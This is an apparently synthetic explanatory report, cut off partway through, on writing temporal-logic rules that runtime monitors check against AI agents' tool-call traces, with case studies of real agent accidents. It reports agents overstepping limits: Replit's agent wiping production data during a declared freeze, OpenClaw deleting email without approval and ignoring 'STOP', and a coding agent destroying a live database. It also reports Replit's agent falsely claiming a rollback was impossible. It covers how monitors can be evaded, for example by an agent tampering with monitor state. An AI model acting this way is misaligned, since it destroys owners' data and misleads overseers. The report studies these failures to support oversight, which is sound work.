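# Which AI agent failures can be written as temporal logic rules

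## Agent traces, temporal logic and four tests for a usable rule

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating rules about the order of events, such as "no refund before an approval". Computer scientists began using it in the 1970s to specify how programs should behave over time. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that act on outside systems under the direction of a language model. An agent's actions leave an ordered record, so a second program can check each action against the rules and block any that would break them. This check always gives the same result for the same record, whereas a language model asked to judge the record may not. However, some harmful runs look exactly like harmless ones, action by action, and some rules depend on facts that the checking program cannot look up. Finding out how much unsafe behaviour the rules can capture therefore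 requires examining each failure separately.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, count a program as an agent if a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses its tool calls and then acts on what they return. A tool is any outside function that the program offers to the model, such as a shell command, an email account or a payment service. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, describe the loop in which the program runs. At each step, the model either calls a tool or replies in text. After a tool call, the program adds the tool's output to the model's input, and the model chooses again. Each tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values supplied for that call.

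Customer service supplies a short example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which agents handle simulated customers, and in one of its tasks a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle. A simplified run could go like this:

1. The agent looks up the customer by name and postcode. Result: customer mei_davis_8935.
2. The agent fetches order #W2890441. Result: delivered, with a steel water bottle at $54.04.
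3. The agent calls return_delivered_order_items with the order number, the bottle's item number and a credit card. Result: return requested.

This ordered record of calls and results is the trace. Between steps 2 and 3, the agent also writes to the customer, lists the details of the return and receives a "yes". The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the first test, requires that "yes" before any change to the database. It also requires the agent to authenticate the customer first and to make at most one tool call at a time. Because the customer's answer is a message and not a tool call, a checking program has to get it from outside the list of calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) has a workable convention for this. It counts only the agent's own actions as steps and puts whatever arrives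 from the user into a store of context that the rules can refer to.

The whole trace is worth keeping because some violations don't show in the final state. Yao and colleagues score a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they acknowledge this limitation. An agent that issues the return without asking violates the policy but still produces the correct database.

### Propositions and operators

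A rule is built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no tests on one step of the trace, such as "this call issues a refund" or "the amount is at most $42". Xiao and colleagues use a fixed set of these tests, covering the tool called, patterns in its arguments or result, the caller's permissions, and running counts such as the number of transfers so far. Ordinary code computes each test without a language model.

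Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with seven temporal operators. Four of these look forward along the trace and three look back.

| Operator | Meaning at a given step | Example | The example in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (always) | true now and at every later step | G(not export) | The agent never exports the customer list. |
| F (eventually) | true now or at some later step | F receipt | At some point the agent sends a receipt. |
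| X (next) | true at the next step | G(refund → X log) | The call right after a refund logs it. |
| U (until) | the first part holds until the second becomes true | (not refund) U authenticate | No refund until the customer has authenticated. |
| Y (previous) | true at the step before | G(cancel → Y lookup) | The call right before a cancellation looked up the booking. |
| O (once) | true now or at some earlier step | G(refund → O authenticate) | A refund requires an authentication at some earlier point. |
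| S (since) | the second part was true at some point, and the first has held ever since | G(view → ((not logout) S login)) | The agent opens an order only if the customer has logged in and not logged out since. |

*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of X, Y, U and S. Here, the steps are numbered from 1 to n, and p and q can be any formulas.

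- X p is true at step i if i < n and p is true at step i + 1.
- Y p is true at step i if i > 1 and p is true at step i − 1.
- p U q is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≥ i and p is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
- p S q is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≤ i and p is true at every step after j, up to and including i.

The other three operators are abbreviations. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) defines F p as "true U p", G p as "not F(not p)", and O p as "true S p". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

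Two details of these definitions cause mistakes. X p is always false at the last step, so a run that ends on a refund breaks the logging rule in the table. U requires its second part to happen, so a run in which the customer only asks about opening hours and never authenticates breaks "(not refund) U authenticate", even though no refund took place. The usual fix is to add "or G(not refund)".

A check that looks at one call at a time cannot catch errors of order, history or count. Xiao and colleagues constructed four traces that contain such errors even though every individual call is legitimate, for instance a refund before the policy check or a third transfer where the limit was two. Such a check misses all four because each of the same calls also occurs in a compliant run.

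### Why finite traces

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in 1977 for programs such as operating systems that in principle never stop, so its standard version applies to infinite traces. An agent's run, however, ends when the customer leaves, the task is done, or somebody stops the program. The version for finite traces, LTLf, has the same syntax, but De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that some formulas change their meaning. For example, G F backup, "always, eventually, a backup", means over an infinite trace that backups keep happening forever. Over a finite trace it means only that the last step is a backup, because no later step remains in which one could happen. The more useful pattern G(complaint → F answer), in which every complaint gets an answer before the run ends, keeps its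 meaning.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the finite reading because an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions. The finite reading also suits checks made during a run. *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor for attempts to talk a language model out of its restrictions over several turns, evaluates the dialogue so far and needs no assumptions about later turns.

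Neither version measures elapsed time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that the operators constrain which events occur and in what order. A separate extension, metric temporal logic, adds time bounds. The lack of time bounds matters less for agents than one might expect, because a program can check a time limit outside the formula. For example, the airline policy in τ²-Bench allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a program can compare two timestamps to decide whether the atomic proposition "this booking is less than 24 hours old" is true.

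### Every deletion needs its own approval

Suppose an agent can delete files, and its owner wants a person to approve each deletion. Approvals come through a tool of their own, so the proposition "approve" is true at a step where that tool returned a yes, and "delete" is true at a step where the agent deletes a file. The formula most people would write first is

G(delete → O approve)

or "whenever the agent deletes, there has been an approval". It is too weak. O looks back over the whole trace and is content with any approval it finds there, so a single yes in the morning licenses every deletion for the rest of the run. The repaired rule is

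G(delete → Y((not delete) S approve))

which means that, as of the step before each deletion, there had been an approval and no deletion since. Each deletion uses up the approval before it. The Y is easy to overlook and the formula fails without it. At the moment of a deletion "not delete" is false, so "(not delete) S approve" is false as well, and the rule would forbid every deletion, approved or not.

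Here are both rules on a trace of five steps. A rule matters only in the rows where the agent deletes.

| Step | Call | O approve | (not delete) S approve | Y((not delete) S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | true | true | false |
| 2 | read | true | true | true |
| 3 | delete | true | false | true |
| 4 | read | true | false | false |
| 5 | delete | true | false | false |

Both rules allow the deletion at step 3, and the harmless read between the approval and that deletion leaves the approval valid. The first rule also allows the deletion at step 5, because the approval at step 1 came before it. The second deletion violates the repaired rule, because the deletion at step 3 already used that approval.

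Both formulas have long been familiar in business process management, where analysts write workflow rules in a language called Declare. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) lists the weak one as Precedence and the repaired one as Alternate Precedence, and writes both with only forward-looking operators. This is always possible because past-only and future-only formulas define the same properties of finite traces. The backward-looking form is closer to how a person would state the rule.

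Every LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that updates its state as it reads each step. An automaton with three states is enough to check the repaired rule.

| Current state | After "approve" | After "delete" | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval in hand (start) | Approval in hand | Broken | No approval in hand |
| Approval in hand | Approval in hand | No approval in hand | Approval in hand |
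| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

On the trace above, the automaton moves to "approval in hand" at step 1, stays there at step 2, moves back at step 3, stays at step 4 and enters "broken" at step 5. No later call leads out of "broken". Barbaro and colleagues draw the same kind of automaton and call such a state a trap state. A monitor is a program outside the model that reads the trace step by step and reports whether it violates a formula. However long the run, the monitor only has to store which of the three states the automaton is in. If it receives each call before the tool executes, it can check the transition first and block the deletion that would lead to "broken", which is called runtime enforcement.

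The repaired rule still does not quite match the English sentence. Two approvals followed by two deletions violate it, because the automaton has no state for two unused approvals. To allow batch approvals, an owner would need a counter outside the formula and a proposition such as "deletions so far do not exceed approvals so far". The formula also does not tie an approval to a particular file, so approval for one file permits the deletion of another. Xiao and colleagues handle such cases with a proposition that compares an argument of the current call with a value stored earlier. Both repairs keep the temporal part simple and put the added complexity in the propositions.

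### Four tests for a usable rule

A formula can look correct and still be useless against a real failure. The four tests below are this report's own and don't come from a published standard. Each includes an example of a rule that fails it.

1. *A formula separates the failing run from acceptable runs of the same task.* In July 2025 the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a project whose tests use the live database, next to a control whose tests use a temporary one. Running the tests is the same call in both, so a rule about that call either permits the disaster or forbids ordinary work.

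2. *A monitor can compute each proposition from the data it receives.* Hong and colleagues quote a benchmark's instruction, "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", which leaves "unsafe" undefined. No code can evaluate that proposition.

3. *The violation shows before the harm.* Take a rule that no command may delete more than 100 rows, where the row count appears only in the command's result. The monitor can withhold the result from the agent, but the rows are gone.

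4. *Someone could have written the rule without knowing of the incident.* A rule that blocks the address an attacker used last week fails. Xiao and colleagues ran into the issue when they derived rules from recorded attacks and scored them on the same attacks. The share of successful attacks fell to 1.7%, against 5.3% with rules written without knowledge of the attacks, and they treat the lower figure as a diagnostic only.

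Whether a rule passes the observation test often depends on what the monitor can access. The airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids an agent to cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. A monitor with access to the reservation database can check this in one query, but a monitor limited to the calls and their results can check it only if the agent looked up the flights first. Xiao and colleagues, who worked from tool names, arguments and call order, left out the policy rules that needed facts from the database. When a rule can be checked also depends on its form. A liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen, cannot be judged violated until the run ends.

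The last test needs the most judgement. A rule clearly passes if a written policy, a standard or a tool's documentation already contained it before the incident. Any other rule passes if a competent engineer, given the task and the list of tools, would plausibly have thought of it. This is hard to judge because hindsight makes almost any rule look plausible.

Changing a rule to pass one test can also make it harder to pass another. The Replit rule passes the first test once it includes the proposition "these tests write to the live database", which is true in the failing run and false in the control. But the monitor then has to find out which database the test suite uses, perhaps by reading a configuration file that the agent never opened, and someone must have thought to check this. The approval rule for deletions would have helped here only if its "delete" proposition also covered a test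 suite that wipes tables as a side effect.

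## What a monitor can state and enforce in theory

A monitor can enforce the rule that deletions need approval, because each violation happens at one particular call, which the monitor can refuse. A rule that every refund gets a receipt is harder to enforce, because the agent may still send a missing receipt later, so no single call breaks the rule. A rule that an agent's public messages reveal nothing about a confidential memo is harder still, because whether the agent obeys it depends on what it would have written if the memo had been different. Computer scientists worked out these differences between the late 1970s and the 2000s, mostly for operating systems and networks, and the results apply to agents with a few adjustments.

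### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a property is the set of runs that obey some rule. In 1977, Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" for rules that forbid something bad and "liveness" for rules that require something good. Alpern and Schneider defined both terms precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat every run as infinite, so a run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever.

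- P is a *safety property* if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies P.

"No refund before authentication" is a safety property because an early refund breaks the rule at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. "The agent eventually sends a receipt" is a liveness property because, however many steps pass without a receipt, the agent could still send one at the next step. The terms have little to do with harm, since a ban on capital letters in file names is a safety property and a requirement that the agent eventually call an ambulance is a liveness property.

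Many rules mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the safety property containing every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. Let L contain the runs in P together with all runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into L. If a beginning has no continuation in P, all its continuations fall outside S and so belong to L.

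Their example of a mixed rule is "until". The formula "(not refund) U authenticate" from the previous section combines a safety property, "no refund before authentication", with a liveness property, "authentication eventually happens". Adding "or G(not refund)" removes the liveness part and leaves only the safety property.

### What halting a run can enforce

The simplest enforcing monitor reads each step before it happens and halts the run if the step would break the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor receives a single run, so the rule has to be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. It has no access to later steps, so it has to halt a run that has broken the rule so far, even if a later step would have fixed the problem, because the program might stop before reaching that step. It also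 has to act after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who takes payment for a service. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery. But it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can still do nothing. Such a monitor likewise would not stop an agent that charges a card and then ends the conversation without booking the flight.

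Monitors for agents usually refuse one call, return an error message and let the model try something else. Schneider also considered this variant, and it does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. The set still includes history-based access control (Basin 2012), which covers rules such as "a refund only after authentication". Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so an owner can write many short rules instead of one long formula.

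A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because its violations are definite and permanent, but halting the program does not prevent them, since time keeps passing. If the limit is set in execution steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

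Two further conditions are important for agents. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor's stored state, which is a concern if both run on one machine and the agent has a shell. The propositions must also cover every way of performing the action a rule governs. Schneider's example rule forbids sending messages after reading a file, and he warns that a program may have many ways to send, some of them well hidden. For an agent with a shell, "send" has to include a web request, a push to a code repository and any script that does either.

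### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a monitor can enforce if it can do more than halt a program. The paper's *edit automaton* can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. Its output must obey the rule, and it must leave a run that already obeys the rule unchanged.

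An edit automaton can enforce rules that a monitor that can only halt cannot, because it can delay actions. Suppose a bookkeeping agent must follow every debit immediately with a credit of the same amount, so the books are wrong between the two entries. A monitor that can only halt must either forbid all debits or risk a debit without a matching credit. An edit automaton withholds the debit, reports success to the agent, and carries out both entries once the credit arrives. If the credit never arrives, it never carries out the debit. Databases handle transactions similarly.

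With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce every safety property and some other rules. If runs may continue forever, it still cannot enforce some rules, such as "every opened resource is eventually closed", an example from Ligatti and colleagues. A program could open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on without end. It closes every resource, but something is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding. If all runs end, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate on a finished run and that a run without actions satisfies.

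Agent runs end, so this appears to make almost every LTLf rule enforceable, but the monitor must be able to pretend that a suppressed action took place. To enforce the receipt rule, for example, it would withhold each refund until the agent sends the receipt. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and later decide that the email should not have gone out. They add that some actions have a different effect if delayed, and that a monitor may lack the secret keys needed to insert others.

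This restriction is severe for agents because the model reads the result of each call before it chooses the next one. A monitor that held back a web search or a shell command would have to return a made-up result. Delaying calls therefore probably works only for those with a predictable reply, such as queued payments and outgoing messages that need no answer, or for changes to a scratch copy of the files.

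### A receipt for every refund

The formula G(refund → F receipt) follows the most common liveness pattern, in which a trigger must eventually be followed by a response. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) works through this pattern with requests and acknowledgements. An unfinished run can't show that the formula is true or false, because the next step may supply a missing receipt or be a refund that never gets one. A monitor that reports only "true", "false" or "inconclusive" would be correct but useless here, since it would report "inconclusive" at every step.

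They therefore split "inconclusive" in two, giving four verdicts. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, adapt these to runs that end:

- *Permanent satisfaction*: the run so far satisfies the formula, and so will every continuation.
- *Temporary satisfaction*: the run so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
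- *Temporary violation*: the run so far violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- *Permanent violation*: the run so far violates the formula, and so will every continuation.

The table applies three rules to one short run, with a monitor that reports verdicts and blocks nothing. The customer never authenticates.

| Step | Call | G(refund → F receipt) | F receipt | G(refund → O authenticate) |
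|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup | temporary satisfaction | temporary violation | temporary satisfaction |
| 2 | refund | temporary violation | temporary violation | permanent violation |
| 3 | receipt | temporary satisfaction | permanent satisfaction | permanent violation |
| 4 | refund | temporary violation | permanent satisfaction | permanent violation |
| End | – | violation | satisfaction | violation |

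The verdict on the receipt rule stays temporary while the run continues. It becomes final when the run ends, with the second refund still lacking a receipt. A blocking monitor would have acted only on the authentication rule, at step 2. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for the packaged skills that agents load, blocks a pending call that breaks a prohibition or precondition, but waits until the end of the run to judge an obligation that depends on a later step. When the session is about to close, Xiao and colleagues' monitor reminds the agent of its unmet obligations and counts as failures only those the agent still leaves undone.

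Once the monitor is built, computing a verdict takes little computation, but the monitor itself can be too large. Bauer and colleagues give a worst-case size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short rules like the ones above need only a few states.

An owner who wants the receipt rule enforced during the run can set a deadline. This version allows two steps:

G(Y Y refund → (receipt or Y receipt))

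or "if there was a refund two steps ago, the agent sends a receipt now or did so one step ago". After a refund at step 4 and some other call at step 5, the monitor refuses everything at step 6 except a receipt. Any violation now happens at a definite step and is permanent, so the rule is a safety property. Xiao and colleagues use the tightest deadline, G(trigger → X response). After the trigger their monitor asks the agent for the required call and rejects any other. The price of a short deadline is that it also forbids harmless orders of work, such as making five refunds and then sending five receipts.

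Even with a deadline, an agent that stops at step 5 breaks nothing and sends nothing, like Schneider's seller. If the agent has to call a "close" tool to end a conversation, a precondition on that call covers the gap:

G(close → (((not refund) S receipt) or not O refund))

The agent may close only if it has made no refund since the last receipt, or no refund at all. This is also a safety property, but it doesn't help if there is a crash or the customer leaves. For something as routine as a receipt, it may be better to have the monitor send it, as an edit automaton would.

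### Secrets and pairs of runs

An agent reads a confidential memo about whether a merger will go ahead and then posts a public notice about Friday's opening hours. Its owner wants the notice to be independent of the memo. Three possible agents serve as examples.

| Agent | Notice if the memo says "yes" | Notice if the memo says "no" | Does the notice reveal the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | closed | no |
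| B | open | open | no |
| C | closed | open | yes |

Every run consists of the same two calls, reading the memo and posting a notice, and no notice mentions the merger. Suppose a formula captured the owner's rule, so that an agent is acceptable exactly when all its runs satisfy the formula. Agent A is acceptable, so its runs "yes, closed" and "no, closed" satisfy the formula. Agent B is also acceptable, so "yes, open" and "no, open" satisfy it too. Agent C's two runs are "yes, closed" and "no, open", which both satisfy the formula, so agent C would count as acceptable even though it leaks the memo every time. This argument doesn't depend on temporal logic, so a more expressive language for single runs would also fail.

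*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave rules of this kind their name. A property is a set of runs, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, in effect a list of the acceptable systems. One of the paper's examples, observational determinism, requires that if two runs look the same to a public observer at the start, they continue to look the same. Agent C fails this requirement because its two runs differ at the start only in the memo but end in different notices.

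Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even with the same memo. For such systems, Clarkson and Schneider describe generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs, there is a possible third run with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. This requirement ignores how likely each run is. An agent that posts "closed" nine times in ten when the memo says "yes", and one time in ten when it says "no", meets the requirement even though its notice is strong evidence about the memo.

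Formal languages for comparing runs do exist. Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014), with colleagues, proposed HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL. In it the owner's rule reads

∀r ∀s (G(input_r = input_s) → G(notice_r = notice_s))

where "input" covers only public inputs: if two runs r and s receive the same public inputs throughout, they produce the same notices throughout. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics that followed and the algorithms for checking and monitoring them. But a monitor attached to one agent run has only r. It could produce an s by running the agent again with a different memo, and Xiao and colleagues mention a defence against planted instructions, MELON, that does rerun the agent with the user's prompt masked. Each rerun covers one pair out of a very large number, and a second run of an agent that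 sends money needs a simulated bank.

Within one run, a monitor can attach a provenance label to data from the memo and restrict where the labelled data goes. Schneider notes in a footnote that monitors claiming to prevent information flow enforce a different rule, one that implies the absence of a leak but is not equivalent to it. A strict version, G(post → not O read_memo), forbids posting anything once the agent has read the memo. It stops agent C from leaking, but also stops agents A and B, which leak nothing. A laxer version labels only text copied from the memo. It lets all three agents post, because "closed" appears nowhere in the memo, so agent C leaks. Any rule between these two requires judging which inputs influenced which words, which a trace does not record. Label-tracking systems for agents, covered in a later section, have to choose a point in this range. Intent poses a related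 problem, because two identical traces always receive the same verdict, even if the agents' intentions differed.

### What richer languages add and cost

LTLf uses a fixed list of yes-or-no propositions and a finite memory, has no clock, and is evaluated on one run at a time. Researchers have extended it to relax each of these limits.

| Addition | An agent rule that needs it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
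| Regular expressions | The agent saves a checkpoint at every second step. | Formulas that are harder to read |
| Data variables | The agent deletes a file only after an approval for that same file. | Memory that grows with the number of files |
| Counters and arithmetic | Deletions so far never exceed approvals so far. | Numbers with no fixed upper limit |
| Real-time bounds | The agent revokes temporary administrator access within ten minutes of granting it. | A trusted clock, and a monitor that can act when the agent does nothing |
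| Branching time | At every point, some sequence of calls could still restore the database. | A model of what each possible call would do |
| Probability | At most one run in 1,000 emails the wrong customer. | Many runs, or a statistical model of the agent |
| Comparison of runs | Public notices do not depend on the memo. | A second run for every comparison |

Regular expressions are the best addition to LTLf because they make it more expressive without increasing its computational complexity. De Giacomo and colleagues use a logic called LDLf that combines the two and can also refer to the verdict on another rule. An owner can therefore write that if the agent permanently violates the approval rule, it must restore the file and notify somebody. Written policies often include such fallback duties.

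Data variables close the gap from the previous section, where approval for one file permitted the deletion of another. Li and colleagues use them in a rule for an agent that processes dashcam video: G((needs_validation(x) and consume(x)) → O valid(x)), for every intermediate result x. In the run they describe, the agent checked the format of its final output but never validated the camera-motion estimate that the output depended on. Without the variable, validating any other result beforehand would have satisfied the rule. Their monitor replaces x with the results that occur in the trace, which leaves variable-free constraints that a standard solver can decide. Checking the rules against one another is harder, because if rules may quantify freely over data, no program can decide in every case whether two of them conflict.

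A rule with a fixed limit, such as five transfers, needs only a few extra states in an ordinary automaton. Comparing two totals that can both grow without limit requires counters, but the monitor can keep them outside the automaton, like the counter for batch approvals in the previous section. This works because the comparison involves only the current call and the past. Schneider did not think the memory such rules require was a problem in practice.

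How a monitor can enforce a time bound depends on whether the bound covers the past or the future. The airline's 24-hour cancellation rule concerns the time before a call, so a proposition checked at the call is enough. The ten-minute rule for administrator access sets a future deadline, which can pass while the agent is idle and there is no call to refuse. A monitor that can insert actions could revoke the access itself after nine minutes.

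Branching-time logics such as CTL add operators for "on some continuation" and "on every continuation". Dantas and colleagues list CTL and a probabilistic relative, PCTL, next to LTL as languages for agent rules, but they define whether a plan obeys a rule by the single trace it produces. A single trace has only one continuation at each step, so "some" and "every" mean the same thing and the extra operators add nothing. Using them properly requires a model of the tools and the database. An owner without such a model can instead use a rule about the trace, such as G(drop_table → O backup), which requires a backup but doesn't check that it works. CTL would not have helped with the memo either because, as Micinski and colleagues note, it refers to only one path at a time.

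A single run cannot violate a limit on probability. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about averages. A rule that the mean response time in each run must be under a second applies to single runs, but a limit on the mean over all runs does not. Some agent monitors still use probability during a run. ProbGuard, which Xiao and colleagues cite, estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold. It can react to dangers that no rule covers, but its verdicts depend on the accuracy of the learned model, and retraining that model can change the verdict on an identical trace.

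## Accidents without an attacker, tested case by case

Wang and colleagues catalogued agent incidents that harmed real users and found that most involved no attacker. The agent was doing an ordinary job and deleted the wrong database or paid the wrong amount. Six such accidents from 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of temporal rules, because the owners clearly wanted to keep what they lost and nobody was trying to evade a monitor.

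### Replit: a test run during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a "code and action freeze". The agent changed the live system anyway, and according to Fortune (2025) it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

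The rule is short:

G(freeze → not write_production)

Lemkin had told the agent this many times, so the rule existed before the incident. "Freeze" isn't a problem either, since the owner can switch it on as a setting, but "write_production" is difficult.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed the accident without access to Replit's logs, so the real agent may have run different commands. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application during a freeze. According to the project's README, the preview, test and production systems share one database. The setup code for the tests recreates the table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and runs `make test` to check its work wipes 1,206 production records, even though nothing in that command refers to a database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. The coding products Codex CLI and Claude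 Code asked for permission instead and lost nothing in three sessions each.

If the real agent typed a command to drop a production table, a monitor that reads commands could have blocked it. If the agent instead ran a test suite, as in the reconstruction, the monitor would have had to find out from the project's files which database the suite uses, and projects store such settings in many different ways. A blunter rule, G(freeze → read_only), permits only commands on a list of harmless ones. It also blocks safe test runs, but some owners would accept that during a freeze.

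The best place for the check is probably the database. Every write arrives there, whether it comes from the agent directly or from a test suite, and a monitor there can determine whether the database holds production data. The monitor would use the same formula but read database statements instead of tool calls. The owner could also make the agent's database account read-only during the freeze, which is simpler and requires no temporal logic.

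According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also told Lemkin afterwards that a rollback was impossible. This was false, since Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that covered database changes. An owner could require the agent to try a rollback before making any such claim, with the rule G(claims_unrecoverable → O try_rollback). But evaluating "claims_unrecoverable" requires interpreting the meaning of a sentence, which ordinary code can't do reliably.

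### OpenClaw: an instruction lost from the context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, an agent program replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits into the model's input. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

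The agent then started deleting emails. Her screenshots show four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and stopped it. Accounts of the damage vary. Wang and colleagues report that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Fortune reports that it deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete. The cause isn't fully settled either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and may have missed one.

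Her instruction, together with the stop messages, becomes

G(discard → ((not stop) S (go_ahead and not stop)))

or "the agent archives or deletes mail only if Yue has told it to go ahead and has not told it to stop since". Her messages are not steps of the trace, so "go_ahead" and "stop" are each true at the first call after such a message arrives. The second "not stop" looks redundant but isn't. If Yue writes "yes" and then "no, wait" between two calls, both propositions are true at the next call, and the shorter formula "(not stop) S go_ahead" would let the deletion through.

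Unlike the approval rule for deleting files, this rule lets one go-ahead cover any number of deletions. That is probably right for an inbox, since few people want to approve 200 deletions one at a time. In the actual run, Yue never gave a go-ahead, so a monitor would have blocked the first deletion, before she had any reason to write "stop".

A monitor helps more here than in the other five accidents. The rule was clear, and the model followed it for weeks until compaction dropped it from the model's input. A monitor only has to store whether the agent currently has permission, and it stores this outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it. The owner then doesn't have to depend on the model behaving well without the instruction, although it may. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna lost the instruction and still deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions.

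The observation test needs some care because OpenClaw ran a command-line mail program through a shell. One comment in the screenshots describes a loop that will continue until everything old is gone, so a single call can delete hundreds of emails, and a monitor that looks for one particular delete command may miss it. A safer monitor would count every mail command as "discard" unless it appears on a short list of commands that only search or read. Yue's approval also needs a set form, because code can recognise a button or a fixed word but not a qualified reply such as "sounds good, though maybe keep the receipts".

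### DataTalks.Club: a yes that would not have helped

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. He published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service AWS with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. That website and DataTalks.Club both used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a "state file".

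1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled.
2. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev missed this.
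4. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev thought this logical and let it run.

The command deleted the production database, the network around it and the automatic backups. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored the data after about a day.

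The obvious remedy is the approval rule from the start of the report, with "destroy" in place of "delete":

G(destroy → Y((not destroy) S approve))

Grigorev never gave a formal approval, so the run violates the rule. But he read the agent's announcement and agreed with it, so he would probably have pressed "yes" if asked. The run would then have satisfied the rule and deleted the same database. The wording of the command doesn't show what it will delete. *Destroy infrastructure*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, explains that `terraform destroy` removes everything in the state file, so the same command can delete three spare test machines or all of a business's infrastructure.

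An approval is worth more if it covers a list of targets and expires when the list could have changed:

G(destroy → Y((not (destroy or change_state)) S approve_plan))

Here "approve_plan" means that Grigorev has approved Terraform's own list of what it will delete. Swapping the state file cancels any earlier approval, and the new list would have included the production database. He might have missed the database, but he had noticed a suspicious list an hour earlier.

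A different rule needs no human reader. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete only what it had just created, which in the notation with data variables is

G(delete(x) → O create(x)), for every resource x.

Before a destroy command runs, the monitor gets the list of targets from Terraform and checks that the trace records the creation of each one. The course database was years old, so the trace has no record of its creation and the monitor blocks the command. Because Grigorev cancelled the first command halfway, the trace might also be missing some new resources. The agent would then be unable to delete a few duplicates, which would do little harm. The rule suits this clean-up job but would be unworkable for general maintenance, where most deletions involve old resources.

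Grigorev's own remedy was to stop letting agents run any Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The ban can be written as G(not terraform), which passes every test, but it removes most of the convenience he wanted from the agent.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody had asked for

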